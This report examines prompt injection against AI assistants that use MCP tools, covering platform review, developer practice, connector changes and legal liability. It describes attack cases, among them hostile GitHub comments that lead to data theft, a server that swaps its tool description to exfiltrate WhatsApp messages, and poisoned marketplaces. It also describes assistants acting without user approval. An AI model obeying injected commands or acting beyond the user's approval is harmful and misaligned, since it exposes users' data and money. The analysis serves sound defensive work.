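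A change on the platform side would take less work. If the applications prompted for every tool not labeled safe, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4 percent. That figure covers only tools that an automatic search had flagged as possibly destructive. Users would also see many more prompts for harmless actions. Yao and colleagues also suggest that platforms tell servers when they obtain human approval, so that a server could refuse only when no one had asked for it. If the platform is honest, this would spare the user a duplicate question, but a developer who handles large payments would still have reason to ask for its own proof of approval.

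### How developers do in practice

Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step on the server, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 82 to 95 percent. Only 0.5 percent block the action until a person has answered. Language models did most of the classification. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models' confirmation ratings for 58. The estimate weights all tools equally, so a student's abandoned project counts as much as a busy service. But popular projects were not clearly better. Among the destructive tools that the search had flagged, 43 percent of those in the 200 most popular repositories had neither a confirmation nor a warning label, compared with 34 percent of those in other repositories.

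Some developers leave out confirmation on purpose. One mapping server skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its instructions, MCP clients "gate destructive tool calls themselves". But 16 of the 25 applications have no approval step by default. Varian's model predicts this free-riding when either of two parties could do the work.

Other measurements can be compared with what OpenAI asks of plugin developers.

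| What OpenAI asks | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Request only the access needed | 81.5% of 254 database servers asked for more than their code appeared to need (Ma and colleagues) |
| Validate every input on the server | Eight of 17 website chatbot products accepted a conversation history that the visitor could forge (Kaya and colleagues) |
| Require human confirmation for irreversible operations | About 90% of destructive tools had none on the server (Yao and colleagues) |
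| Keep audit logs | None of those eight products showed the forged messages to the site's owner (Kaya and colleagues) |

OpenAI wrote its guide for plugins that it reviews, but these researchers studied public servers and website chatbots, most of which never went through such a review. The results therefore describe developers more broadly, not how many of OpenAI's plugins break the guide. OpenAI also tells developers to use the platform's confirmation prompts for destructive actions, so a server without its own prompts may partly comply.

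Login checks are weak as well, although OpenAI tells developers to verify and enforce scopes on every call. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools without logging in. An attacker can use these open servers directly, without injecting anything. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program access to an account, and found at least one flaw in every one.

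### Whether small developers can keep up

The forged histories in Kaya and colleagues' study were possible because developers made an elementary mistake. Their eight products, in use on about 8,000 websites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back without checking it. A visitor could add a false system message, which made some attacks three to eight times as likely to succeed. The developer of the most popular product fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, but many of the other products remained vulnerable.

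The website owners who use these products often have even less expertise. When Kaya and colleagues visited 162 sites with a visible chatbot, 37 of the chatbots didn't work. Thirty of those were on sites where the owner had to arrange access to a model, and 13 had run out of credit with OpenAI. Owners who don't notice that their chatbot has stopped working are unlikely to read its audit log.

Many MCP servers also seem to be short-lived. In *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Padilla (2026) confirmed 464 servers in one scan and found that 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later. Some may only have moved or been offline during the second scan. Still, a developer who runs a server for only a few days will not commission the security review that OpenAI recommends before launch.

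Small developers can still manage much of the list. A read-only database account costs nothing extra, and fixing a recipient or capping an amount takes a few lines of code. Having the server keep a running total for a daily limit is also modest work. Round-the-clock monitoring, a security review and a confirmation page with secure sign-in are much harder for one person. A larger supplier could provide these once for many developers, as web frameworks did with protection against forged requests. For example, the payment company behind a small refund tool could enforce the limits and host the confirmation page.

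A developer without such a supplier can still leave the dangerous function out. For example, a refund tool could only prepare the refund, and the shop owner would issue it on the payment company's own site. Such a tool cannot pay anyone itself and needs no confirmation page.

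## The rules platforms write for developers, and how they are enforced

A developer who leaves out a dangerous function may lose customers to a competitor who offers it. The large platforms remove that pressure for financial transactions. OpenAI does not list plugins that transfer money or trade investments. Anthropic does not list software that moves money or executes financial transactions without Anthropic's written agreement, so the refund tool in the earlier example would probably need permission.

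These bans are part of a larger set of written rules that divide responsibility for preventing harm. MCP has rules for every assistant and server that uses it, and each platform adds its own for its directory, the catalogue where users find tools.

### "Must" and "should" in the Model Context Protocol

Technical standards give a few words in capitals a fixed meaning. The Internet Engineering Task Force defines MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, but they have to understand and weigh the consequences first. A product can therefore conform to a standard without following every SHOULD, as long as it follows every MUST.

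The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends human control over tool calls but does not require it. According to the version of 28 July 2026, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. The protocol also recommends that applications show users which tools the model can reach, signal when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. The table shows how the same page of the specification divides the main security duties.

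| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, clean outputs | Server | MUST |
| Treat tool annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Platform | MUST |
| Give a person the ability to deny calls | Platform | SHOULD |
| Ask before sensitive operations and show the inputs first | Platform | SHOULD |
| Check results before the model reads them | Platform | SHOULD |
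| Log the use of tools | Platform | SHOULD |

MCP therefore places most of its absolute requirements on the developer and most of its recommendations on the platform, although only the platform can see the conversation. A strict duty to ask a person would rule out programs that use MCP with no user present, such as a job that sorts files overnight, so there is a reasonable case against one. But the standard could have required each platform either to ask or to apply a rule that the user or employer had set in advance. An assistant that runs every call without asking can conform to MCP if its makers think they have a good reason. Most of the open-source applications that Yao and colleagues examined work this way by default.

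The specification's overview has stricter wording, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives requirement words their defined force only in capitals. The sentence with a capitalised requirement word only recommends that implementers build good consent and authorisation steps. A protocol can define the format of a message but not whether anyone approved it, and the same sentence states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

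The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol uses the same wording on human control as the March 2025 version. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes and 12 minor ones, none of them to the advice on consent.

One of the major changes is that MCP no longer keeps track of sessions. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, now gives the model an identifier to send back. An injected command could make the model send a different identifier, so MCP advises developers to have their servers check on every call that the user is allowed to use the identifier received. The security company Akamai says the update ends some older risks, including servers sending users unprompted questions, but argues that it leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries.

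### The National Security Agency's guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) addressed these gaps in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026). The NSA compares MCP to early web protocols, whose designers also left a lot unspecified, and concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

The NSA particularly criticizes how products handle user approval. Many products ask the user to connect an account and then allow individual actions, but some cannot record these approvals as rules. A server that the user has already approved can often gain new functions or reach new data without further approval.

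Most of the NSA's recommendations are for the organisation that adopts MCP. It should:

- choose servers that someone still maintains, and review their code strictly;
- run a server on its own machines when the data are private;
- keep tools that handle public data apart from tools that handle sensitive data;
- send outgoing traffic through a filter that allows only approved destinations;
- confine each tool to a sandbox;
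- inspect each tool's output before another tool receives it;
- log every call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.

The NSA points out that an organisation can do most of this with standard software, without waiting for changes to MCP. That is a good practical reason to give the work to employers when the server is inside the company's own network, but it applies less well to assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic counts connector calls at its own proxy, according to its guide for Anthropic directory developers, so those calls go from Anthropic's systems to the tool developer's server. They may never pass through a filter on the employer's network, and a person at home has no such filter.

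In the guidance, the NSA also calls for clearer protocol specifications, so it doesn't leave all the work to the adopting organisation. But the NSA has no power over MCP's maintainers, and the version they released two months later did not change the consent wording.

### How OpenAI reviews a plugin

A platform can make its own rules binding because it controls admission to its directory. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the process for a plugin with an MCP server:

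1. The developer verifies an identity, either personal or business. OpenAI rejects plugins published under an unverified name.
2. The developer uploads a package with the plugin's public description and any written instructions for the model. Automated checks look for problems in both.
3. The developer proves control of the server's web domain by placing a code there. OpenAI then connects to the server and scans its tools.
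4. The developer supplies a test account with sample data, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not.
5. OpenAI's review team examines the submission. The developer has to fix setup errors beforehand, but can leave other automated findings for the team to consider.
6. OpenAI approves the plugin or emails the reasons for rejecting it. The developer can reply with an appeal.
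7. The developer publishes the approved plugin, and OpenAI scans its server daily from then on.

The scan in the third step collects each tool's name, description, input format and annotations. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says that if the server labels a tool as able to make changes, a developer cannot override the label by telling reviewers the tool is "functionally read-only". The developer has to correct the label on the server and scan again.

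OpenAI's guidelines also require a tool's description to match what the tool does, including side effects. The description must not steer the model towards one plugin over another, tell the model to call another company's plugin, seek secrets or override the platform's safeguards, even in encoded form. The developer must list every operation as a separate tool. Otherwise, a plugin could offer one general tool that runs any operation the model specifies, and reviewers would never see the individual operations.

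Some of the rules limit what a developer can do about prompt injection. A plugin may not request the full conversation or try to reconstruct it from the pieces it receives, so the developer can't use the context to recognise an injected call. MCP's limit on what servers see has the same effect. For purchases, plugins must usually send the user to the developer's website to pay, so the user confirms the purchase on the shop's checkout page, outside the assistant.

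### Anthropic's two levels of review

Anthropic admits tools more quickly and labels them by how closely it has reviewed them. It scans a submitted server automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. Connectors that seem highly useful may get a slower review, in which people test each tool, and then a "Verified" label. Anthropic tells users that this label does not mean the connector has had a security audit. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access to the user's data as any others, though Claude first shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed the connector in depth.

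Anthropic's *Submitting to the Connectors Directory* requires developers to accept seven policy statements, one of them about prompt injection. Anthropic rejects descriptions that tell Claude to call tools the user didn't ask for, fetch instructions from elsewhere, or ignore its system instructions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Verified person or business | Verified contact details |
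| Control of the server's domain | Developer proves it with a code | Policy requires it, but the directory asks for no technical proof |
| Review before listing | Automated checks and a review team | Automated scan; closer review for some |
| Later changes to tools | Automated checks before a new definition goes live | Developer makes them without resubmitting |
| Removal | At any time, without notice; developer can appeal | At any time, for any reason |

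Microsoft says its marketplace certification policies have a separate section, with its own security requirements, for connectors and agents in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building assistants.

None of this applies to a tool that a user adds by hand. Anyone with a server's web address can connect the server to Claude as a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed. OpenAI likewise sends developers of private tools to a route outside the directory.

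Review can also justify removing a confirmation prompt. Claude normally asks before a connector opens an outside link. A developer can submit a list of its own destinations for which Claude will skip the question, and Anthropic's reviewers delete any that the developer doesn't own. Unlike an unchecked tool annotation, this list is reviewed before Claude relies on it, and it affects only the question about opening links.

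### What review can and cannot catch

A reviewer can run a tool labelled as read-only and see whether a record changes. A scanner can compare a tool's description with its input format, or find an instruction for the model to ignore other plugins. These checks work for problems already present when the tool is submitted. Most of what they find is probably carelessness. Anthropic reported that missing annotations caused 30 percent of rejections from the directory in early 2026.

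An injected command usually isn't present when the platform reviews a tool. Reviewers test a mail tool with the developer's sample messages, and it passes because it works correctly. Months later, the same tool delivers an attacker's email. OpenAI requires three refusal tests, but none has to cover injection. Its examples, for an imaginary note-taking plugin, are user requests to transfer $100, to delete every note, and to see another workspace's notes. An example with a hostile instruction inside a note would test the assistant as much as the plugin.

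Reviewers can't test combinations either. ChatGPT had 1,933 third-party connectors at the end of June 2026, which make almost 1.9 million pairs.

A dishonest developer can also behave well until the review is over. MCP now forbids servers from varying their list of tools between connections, which makes it harder to show reviewers a special version. But MCP still allows the list to change over time and to depend on which account signs in. The reviewer uses an account that the developer supplied, so the developer could still show that account a different list.

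The NSA describes a demonstration of such a switch. A malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after the second use. The new description led the assistant to take the user's WhatsApp messages from a separate, legitimate server and expose them without asking for approval.

Some catalogues offer little protection even when a tool is first listed. In April 2026, researchers at OX Security breached nine of the 11 MCP marketplaces they tested, according to techfordev's *Anthropic Won't Fix the MCP Vulnerability*, which summarises a report in The Register. One method was marketplace poisoning, in which an attacker gets a hostile entry into the catalogue.

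When review fails, the platform can still remove the tool. WIRED reported in 2023 that a ChatGPT plugin had been removed for acting without the user's approval. Removal is quick and needs no proof of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to remove a tool for any reason. But someone has to notice the problem first. OpenAI investigates reports from users, who may not know that an assistant did anything wrong. Anthropic writes in its developer terms that it is "not obligated to monitor" listed software, although it may test the software at any time and its directory policy mentions ongoing reviews.

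### Changes after approval

Developers can change a tool at any time after approval because it runs on a computer the platform doesn't control. OpenAI deals with this by keeping a copy of each tool's approved definition and scanning for changes daily. If a scan finds a new tool, ChatGPT doesn't offer it until it passes automated checks. If a tool's description or inputs have changed, ChatGPT uses the old definition until the new one passes. ChatGPT stops offering a deleted tool as soon as a scan detects the deletion.

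OpenAI gives the example of a developer who adds a create_note tool, lets the search tool accept a folder name, and deletes archive_note. If the checks approve the new tool but hold the change to search, users get create_note, lose archive_note, and keep the old search tool.

This system controls what the model learns about a tool, but not what the tool does. OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and warns developers that changes to a server take effect before a scan can discover them. The search tool could start sending each query to an advertiser without changing its name, description or inputs, and the scan would find no difference. Platforms could close that gap by hosting the code themselves, as Iqbal and colleagues suggested in 2023, but developers whose tools depend on their own databases and systems could hand over only part of their code.

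OpenAI seems to have been stricter at first. On its developer forum, jbrodriguez asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small change to one tool description had not reached ChatGPT. jbrodriguez was told that OpenAI stored a reviewed snapshot, and that any change to a tool's name, description or inputs needed a new submission. A frozen snapshot is safer if a developer turns hostile, but it delays corrections, including those to misleading descriptions. With more than 20,000 tools in the catalogue, a review team would also have many small edits to read.

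Anthropic asks for less. It says the developer of a listed server can add, change or remove tools just by putting the new version online. Changing the connector's display name, however, requires a new review. These rules make sense for preventing impersonation, but an injected command is more dangerous when a connector keeps its name and gains a tool for deleting files than when it only changes its name. Files in a listed plugin get more scrutiny than a server's tools, because Anthropic repeats its security scan on every new version of the plugin.

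Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave. Few users could do this, because they'd have to remember what a connector could do when they approved it and then notice a new function that the assistant may call only when an attacker asks for it.

### How often connectors change

The earlier figure of 931 changed connectors out of 2,517, or 37 percent, comes from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, the firm tracked connectors that were already live and recorded changes to their tools, descriptions, inputs, permissions and instructions.

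That figure covers every recorded change, including reworded descriptions, not just changes to permissions. The changes that most directly affect what an assistant can do were much rarer.

| Change during the six weeks | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools that changed which inputs they accept | 664 tools |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 connectors |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 scopes |
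| Connectors that changed the addresses they communicate with | 50 connectors |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete | 21 connectors |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 tools |

The 21 connectors that went from read-only to write access are 0.8 percent of those tracked. Slack's connector went from one scope to 34, the payment company Brex's added 16, and Dropbox's added eight. If PromptArmor counted these scopes the same way as its total, these three connectors account for 57 of the 86 new scopes.

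The headline rate of one change every nine minutes has a similar explanation. That rate works out to about 6,700 changes over six weeks, of which the 18 busiest vendors made 1,898. Datadog, a monitoring service, made 310. 63 percent of connectors didn't change at all.

OpenAI caused part of the drift by adding a field to ChatGPT during the study where connector developers can write general instructions for the model. The number of connectors using it rose from zero to 283. Most use it to explain how their tools work. A connector from a company called Aleph uses it to tell the assistant to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete, and PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include the user's sensitive data. OpenAI now reviews these instructions along with the tools they affect.

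PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it benefits if customers find these numbers alarming. The rarer changes still deserve attention. An employer may have approved Slack's connector when it had 14 tools. By the end of June it had 32, including tools that delete and edit messages. OpenAI classified 196 of the tools added to existing ChatGPT connectors as destructive.

Adding a new scope normally sends the user back to a sign-in page, where they can refuse it. Adding a new tool within a scope the user has already granted doesn't require this step. This is another drawback of the broad permissions that developers often request at the start, because they also cover tools that nobody has written yet.

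Microsoft advises customers to record each tool's description, inputs and permissions when they deploy it, and to review later changes before using the tool for sensitive work, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*. Microsoft also recommends turning on only the tools that each agent needs. A large company can do this, and the administrator settings described earlier help because they can keep newly added actions off by default.

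Having the platform do this once would take less work overall. OpenAI already compares the old and new definitions every day. It could suspend any connector that gains its first tool for making changes until each user or administrator accepts the new tool. There were 21 such cases in six weeks across both platforms, so most people would rarely be asked, and the requests would add little to approval fatigue. Users can also understand the decision, which is whether a service they let read their files may now delete them.

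### Who fixes a reported flaw

Directory rules set out what developers must do when someone reports a flaw. Anthropic's terms, for example, require developers to have a way to receive reports and to investigate them with reasonable care. Such a rule works when everyone agrees on who is responsible for the flaw.

In March 2024, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, reported weaknesses in how ChatGPT plugins handled logins. One was in ChatGPT's procedure for installing plugins, another was in PluginLab (a framework developers used to build plugins), and others were in individual plugins. OpenAI and the developers each fixed the mistakes in their own code, and the fix to PluginLab protected every plugin built on it.

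Responsibility for a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, was also easy to assign. The program accepted inputs without verifying them, so an attacker could run code on the tester's computer. According to the NSA, the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic, mentioned earlier, was about how an assistant starts a server on the user's own computer. The assistant's software runs a command from its settings. Anthropic declined to change this design, which left the developers who build on MCP's software kits to control what goes into the command.

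Anthropic's position is sound when users write the command themselves, because the feature exists to start programs and the kit can't distinguish a command the user wants from an unwanted one. It is weaker when a product builds the command from a web form or a downloaded file. In that case the product's developer has made an old, avoidable mistake, similar to the one behind SQL injection, and is best placed to fix it. But a kit with many thousands of users could help prevent this mistake, for instance by accepting only programs from an approved list unless the developer chooses otherwise. The browser makers' experience with cookies suggests that such a default can achieve a lot when most developers never change the setting. The changes that MCP's maintainers listed for July 2026 include none to how a local server starts.

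Responsibility for a flaw is hardest to assign when no code is wrong. In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the kind of data theft through GitHub's MCP server that Willison warned about. For the attack to work, the project's owner only had to ask an assistant to look through public comments, one of which contained an injected command.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub's server code had no bug and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because the assistant had combined the private data with the public project. On that view, the platform is responsible for the fix and could limit each session to one project. The NSA instead blames the blanket access that users granted, which let the tools read and write in every project, public or private, when the task needed only one.

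Both explanations correctly identify a change that would have stopped the attack, and either change could be made without the other. In 2025, GitHub already let users limit access by creating a login token that covered only chosen projects. But users had to know about this option and make a new token for each kind of task, so granting access to everything was easier.

GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode to its server. In this mode, the server doesn't show the model any text in public projects written by people who don't have permission to change the code. This blocks strangers' comments, but also the bug reports they write in good faith, which the project's owner often wants the assistant to read.

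## Who pays when harm occurs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with the day's email, and an injected command in one message causes it to pay a false invoice for $9,000 through a payment tool that another company built. The attacker owes the money back but has probably disappeared. The user then bears the loss, or the user's employer does if the money came from a company account, unless a contract or a law shifts it to the platform, the tool developer or the bank.

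### What users agree to

Platforms use their standard contracts to try to leave the loss with the user. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, state that "we are not responsible for" third-party services. Under its *Service terms* (2026), users connect apps at their own risk and are "solely responsible for the actions" they take using them.

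A newer clause in OpenAI's service terms leaves users little room to argue that they aren't responsible for an action the assistant took. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the clause to 30 September 2026. It makes users responsible for what OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots, and "related agentic features" do on their behalf, including any transactions. Users must also set limits, review actions, monitor their accounts and "promptly raise any errors with the relevant financial institution or payment provider".

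Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and place the risk of third-party integrations on the user too. The definition of an action covers things Claude does on the user's behalf "based on your Inputs", so a user could argue that a payment prompted by a stranger's email was based on the stranger's input. Anthropic could answer that its terms allow for third-party content in inputs, and that the user asked Claude to read the email.

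Winning that argument would bring the user little money, because both companies cap what they pay. OpenAI's cap is the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's is the greater of $100 and six months' payments. For someone who pays $20 a month, that comes to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Either amount is less than 3 percent of the $9,000.

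OpenAI's consumer terms also send most disputes to individual arbitration and bar class actions, although users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account and can still use small claims court. The class action bar matters because one successful prompt injection can reach many users. If 10,000 people each lose $300, few will find a separate claim worth the trouble, and the platform may never pay for a failure that cost users $3 million in total.

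### What businesses and developers agree to

An employer gets a higher liability cap, but the platform accepts little more responsibility. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, third-party features are not part of Anthropic's services and "Anthropic is not responsible for them". OpenAI also disclaims liability for third-party services in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, and lists "security failures" among the problems it is not liable for.

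Both companies indemnify business customers, meaning that they promise to cover legal claims against them, when the claim is that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. This promise would not help an employer whose assistant sent a client's files to an attacker.

Both agreements cap liability at 12 months' fees. A company with 40 users at $25 a month pays $12,000 a year, so the cap alone would not stop it from recovering the $9,000. It would still have to show that the platform, not the third-party tool, was at fault. OpenAI's agreement lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaks its own security commitments, the customer can also claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but only up to the cap. For trial features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reduce the limit to the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees, so an employer that lets a beta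 feature make payments takes on nearly all the risk.

Developers accept more liability than users do. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), the developer is "solely responsible" for the app and must cover third-party claims against OpenAI that relate to the app. OpenAI caps its liability to the developer at $100. Both promise "reasonable and appropriate" security measures, OpenAI for its services and the developer for its systems.

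Anthropic asks developers in its directory to cover any claims or damages related to their software "or users' interactions with it". That wording is broad enough to include the false invoice. The command arrived through a mail tool and Anthropic's model followed it, but the user's loss is related to the payment tool, so Anthropic could ask the payment tool's developer for reimbursement.

| Agreement | Most the platform pays | Who covers claims by outsiders |
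|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Greater of 12 months' fees and $100 | Individuals have no such duty |
| Anthropic, individuals | Greater of six months' fees and $100 | User covers claims arising from use of the service and its actions |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | OpenAI for intellectual property; customer for its content, its own applications and misuse |
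| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, apart from its indemnity | Anthropic for intellectual property; customer for its data and misuse |
| OpenAI, developers | $100 | Developer |
| Anthropic, directory developers | No amount given | Developer |

The contracts therefore tend to put more of the loss on the parties that see less of the session. The user sees the least and bears the loss first. The developer sees only the calls to its own tool and must indemnify the platform. The platform sees the whole session and pays the least. This may suit the platform, but it gives the platform less reason to spend money on prevention, especially where it could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

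An indemnity is also worth only what the developer can pay. If the developer is a student who can't cover the platform's losses, neither the platform nor the user has any real protection.

All of these limits apply only as far as the law permits. Both consumer contracts acknowledge that some places do not allow them.

### Product liability in the European Union

European law overrides the caps for some kinds of harm. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. The injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament, and they count software as a product. A recital (explanatory paragraph) reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* names applications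 and AI systems as examples. Software counts whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, including through "inter-connection". In a prompt injection attack, each tool may work as designed, and the danger comes from combining them. A platform that invites users to connect a mail tool and a file tool would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee the combination.

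Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements, and a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, as Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* explains. The presumption applies where the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

The platform cannot avoid liability by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a producer's liability if a defect also caused the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. Under Article 15, a contract cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so neither a $100 liability cap nor an "at your own risk" clause would protect the platform from that person's claim.

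The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component was integrated or connected under the product maker's control. That control is hard to establish for an assistant's tools because, under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending a brand. A platform could argue that its directory does no more than that. An injured user could reply that the platform reviews the tool, supplies its description to the model and decides when to call it. If the platform loses, the user can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies then decide how to split it. If the platform wins, the developer may still be liable for its tool as a separate product.

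The maker of the whole product can agree by contract not to recover its payments from a small or very small company that supplied a software component, but the platforms' current developer terms provide for that recovery. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which covers many hobbyists' MCP servers.

But the directive does not cover the false invoice. It compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The recitals exclude purely financial loss and breaches of privacy on their own. The harms that attackers most want to cause, such as emptying a bank account or copying private letters through an injected command, therefore fall outside the directive.

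Individuals have a stronger claim under the directive when their files are deleted. A user who loses ten years of family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, unless they can be restored free from a backup. A company whose files are deleted has no claim under the directive, because it excludes data used for professional purposes and gives the right to compensation only to a "natural person", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* sets out. The company has to rely on its contract or on national law. Individuals can use these too, since the directive leaves national claims for breach of contract or fault in place.

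An injured user who clicked "allow" may receive less compensation but does not automatically lose the claim. Courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. However, under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe just by adding a warning, and a confirmation prompt that most people approve by habit looks much like such a warning.

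### European duties that may show who was at fault

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements. It does not provide compensation for victims, but a breach of these requirements can help prove that a product was defective. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

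The European Union (2024, Article 13) requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", so that the components do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to the component's maintainer.

This duty clearly covers a software library that a platform builds into its desktop application. It fits a remote tool less well, since the user may connect the tool after buying the product and the code stays on the developer's server. The act covers a manufacturer's own remote processing if the product needs it to work, which probably includes the servers behind an assistant's desktop or phone application. Another company's mail service is less clearly a component of that application. If regulators decide that it is not, the platform's duty of care will not cover such services,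 through which many injected commands enter.

The EU's AI Act addresses suppliers more directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The agreement could help with prompt injection by requiring a tool's developer to state which parts of a result outsiders wrote. An assistant that reads email and pays bills is probably not high-risk, so its platform can connect tools without this kind of agreement.

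### Negligence and agency in the United States

American law has no single rule for losses from prompt injection. A user could sue the platform or the developer for negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and resulting damage. Under a well-known test that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

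For the invoice, the result of the test depends on the platform's other controls. Suppose again that one payment in 10,000 comes from an attack, so the expected loss on a $9,000 payment is 90 cents. On the earlier estimates, an ordinary prompt costs 9 cents of the user's time and stops 13.6 percent of attacks, which saves about 12 cents. A platform that paid without asking the user would have skipped a precaution worth its cost. If an automatic reviewer had already checked the payment, the prompt would save only about half a cent, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

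A negligence claim could be barred or capped before any of this matters. Many American states do not allow such claims for purely financial loss, particularly between parties who have a contract, so a claim over the invoice may fail there for nearly the same reason that it fails under the European directive. The contracts' liability caps also apply to negligence, unless a court refuses to enforce them. California, whose law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, does not let companies limit their liability for deliberate wrongdoing, but that rule does not cover a model fooled by an attacker.

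If the claim survives, most states divide the loss by degree of fault. A jury might assign 50 percent to the platform, 30 percent to the payment tool's developer and 20 percent to a user who clicked "allow" without reading. The user would then recover at most $7,200. The click is evidence of how careful the user was, but the platform's own data on how often people approve dangerous actions are a reason not to give it much weight.

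The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even though people call these assistants agents. The program cannot owe duties or pay damages. Agency law matters more for staff, because a person who appoints a human agent is bound by what the agent does within its authority. An employee who approves a payment as part of the job usually binds the employer, and some states, including California, restrict employers from passing ordinary business losses on to staff.

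### Undoing an electronic mistake

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts that programs make, even if no person reviewed them. Section 10 gives individuals a right, which a contract cannot remove, to undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" and the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the error, return what they received or follow reasonable instructions about it, and not have benefited from it.

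The typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 at an automated checkout that has no review page. An injected purchase differs because the shopper's own assistant made the mistake. A court would have to decide whether an error by a person's program is an error "made by the individual". If not, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which gives the shopper less protection.

Here a confirmation does shift the loss, because the buyer can no longer undo the purchase under Section 10 if the shop showed the order and let the buyer correct it. The outcome is less clear if the assistant itself clicked through the review page, since the shop offered a chance to correct the error but no person saw it. An honest shop would have good reason to require a sign, such as a passkey, that a person had looked at the order.

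Section 10 does little for the user who paid the false invoice. It lets the user cancel a deal, which helps when a real shop has shipped 40 unwanted printers. The user already has a right to get the money back from a criminal who never supplied anything, but has no way to collect it.

### Payment rules on both sides of the Atlantic

The bank is therefore the most promising source of a refund, and its duty depends mainly on whether the user authorised the payment.

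In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers against transfers that someone else started without actual authority and from which the consumer gained nothing. A consumer who reports a lost card or login within two business days of learning of the loss bears at most $50. After that, the limit is $500, but there is no limit for subsequent transfers if the consumer leaves an unauthorised transfer unreported for more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. The consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits.

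If the user approved the $9,000 payment, the bank will treat it as authorised, even though the invoice was false. If the assistant paid without asking, the bank can point out that the user gave it access and that the law does not protect consumers against a person they gave access to. The user can answer that a program is not a person, and that the attacker, to whom the user gave no access, started the transfer through it. In 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of criminals who trick people into revealing their login details and then move the money themselves.

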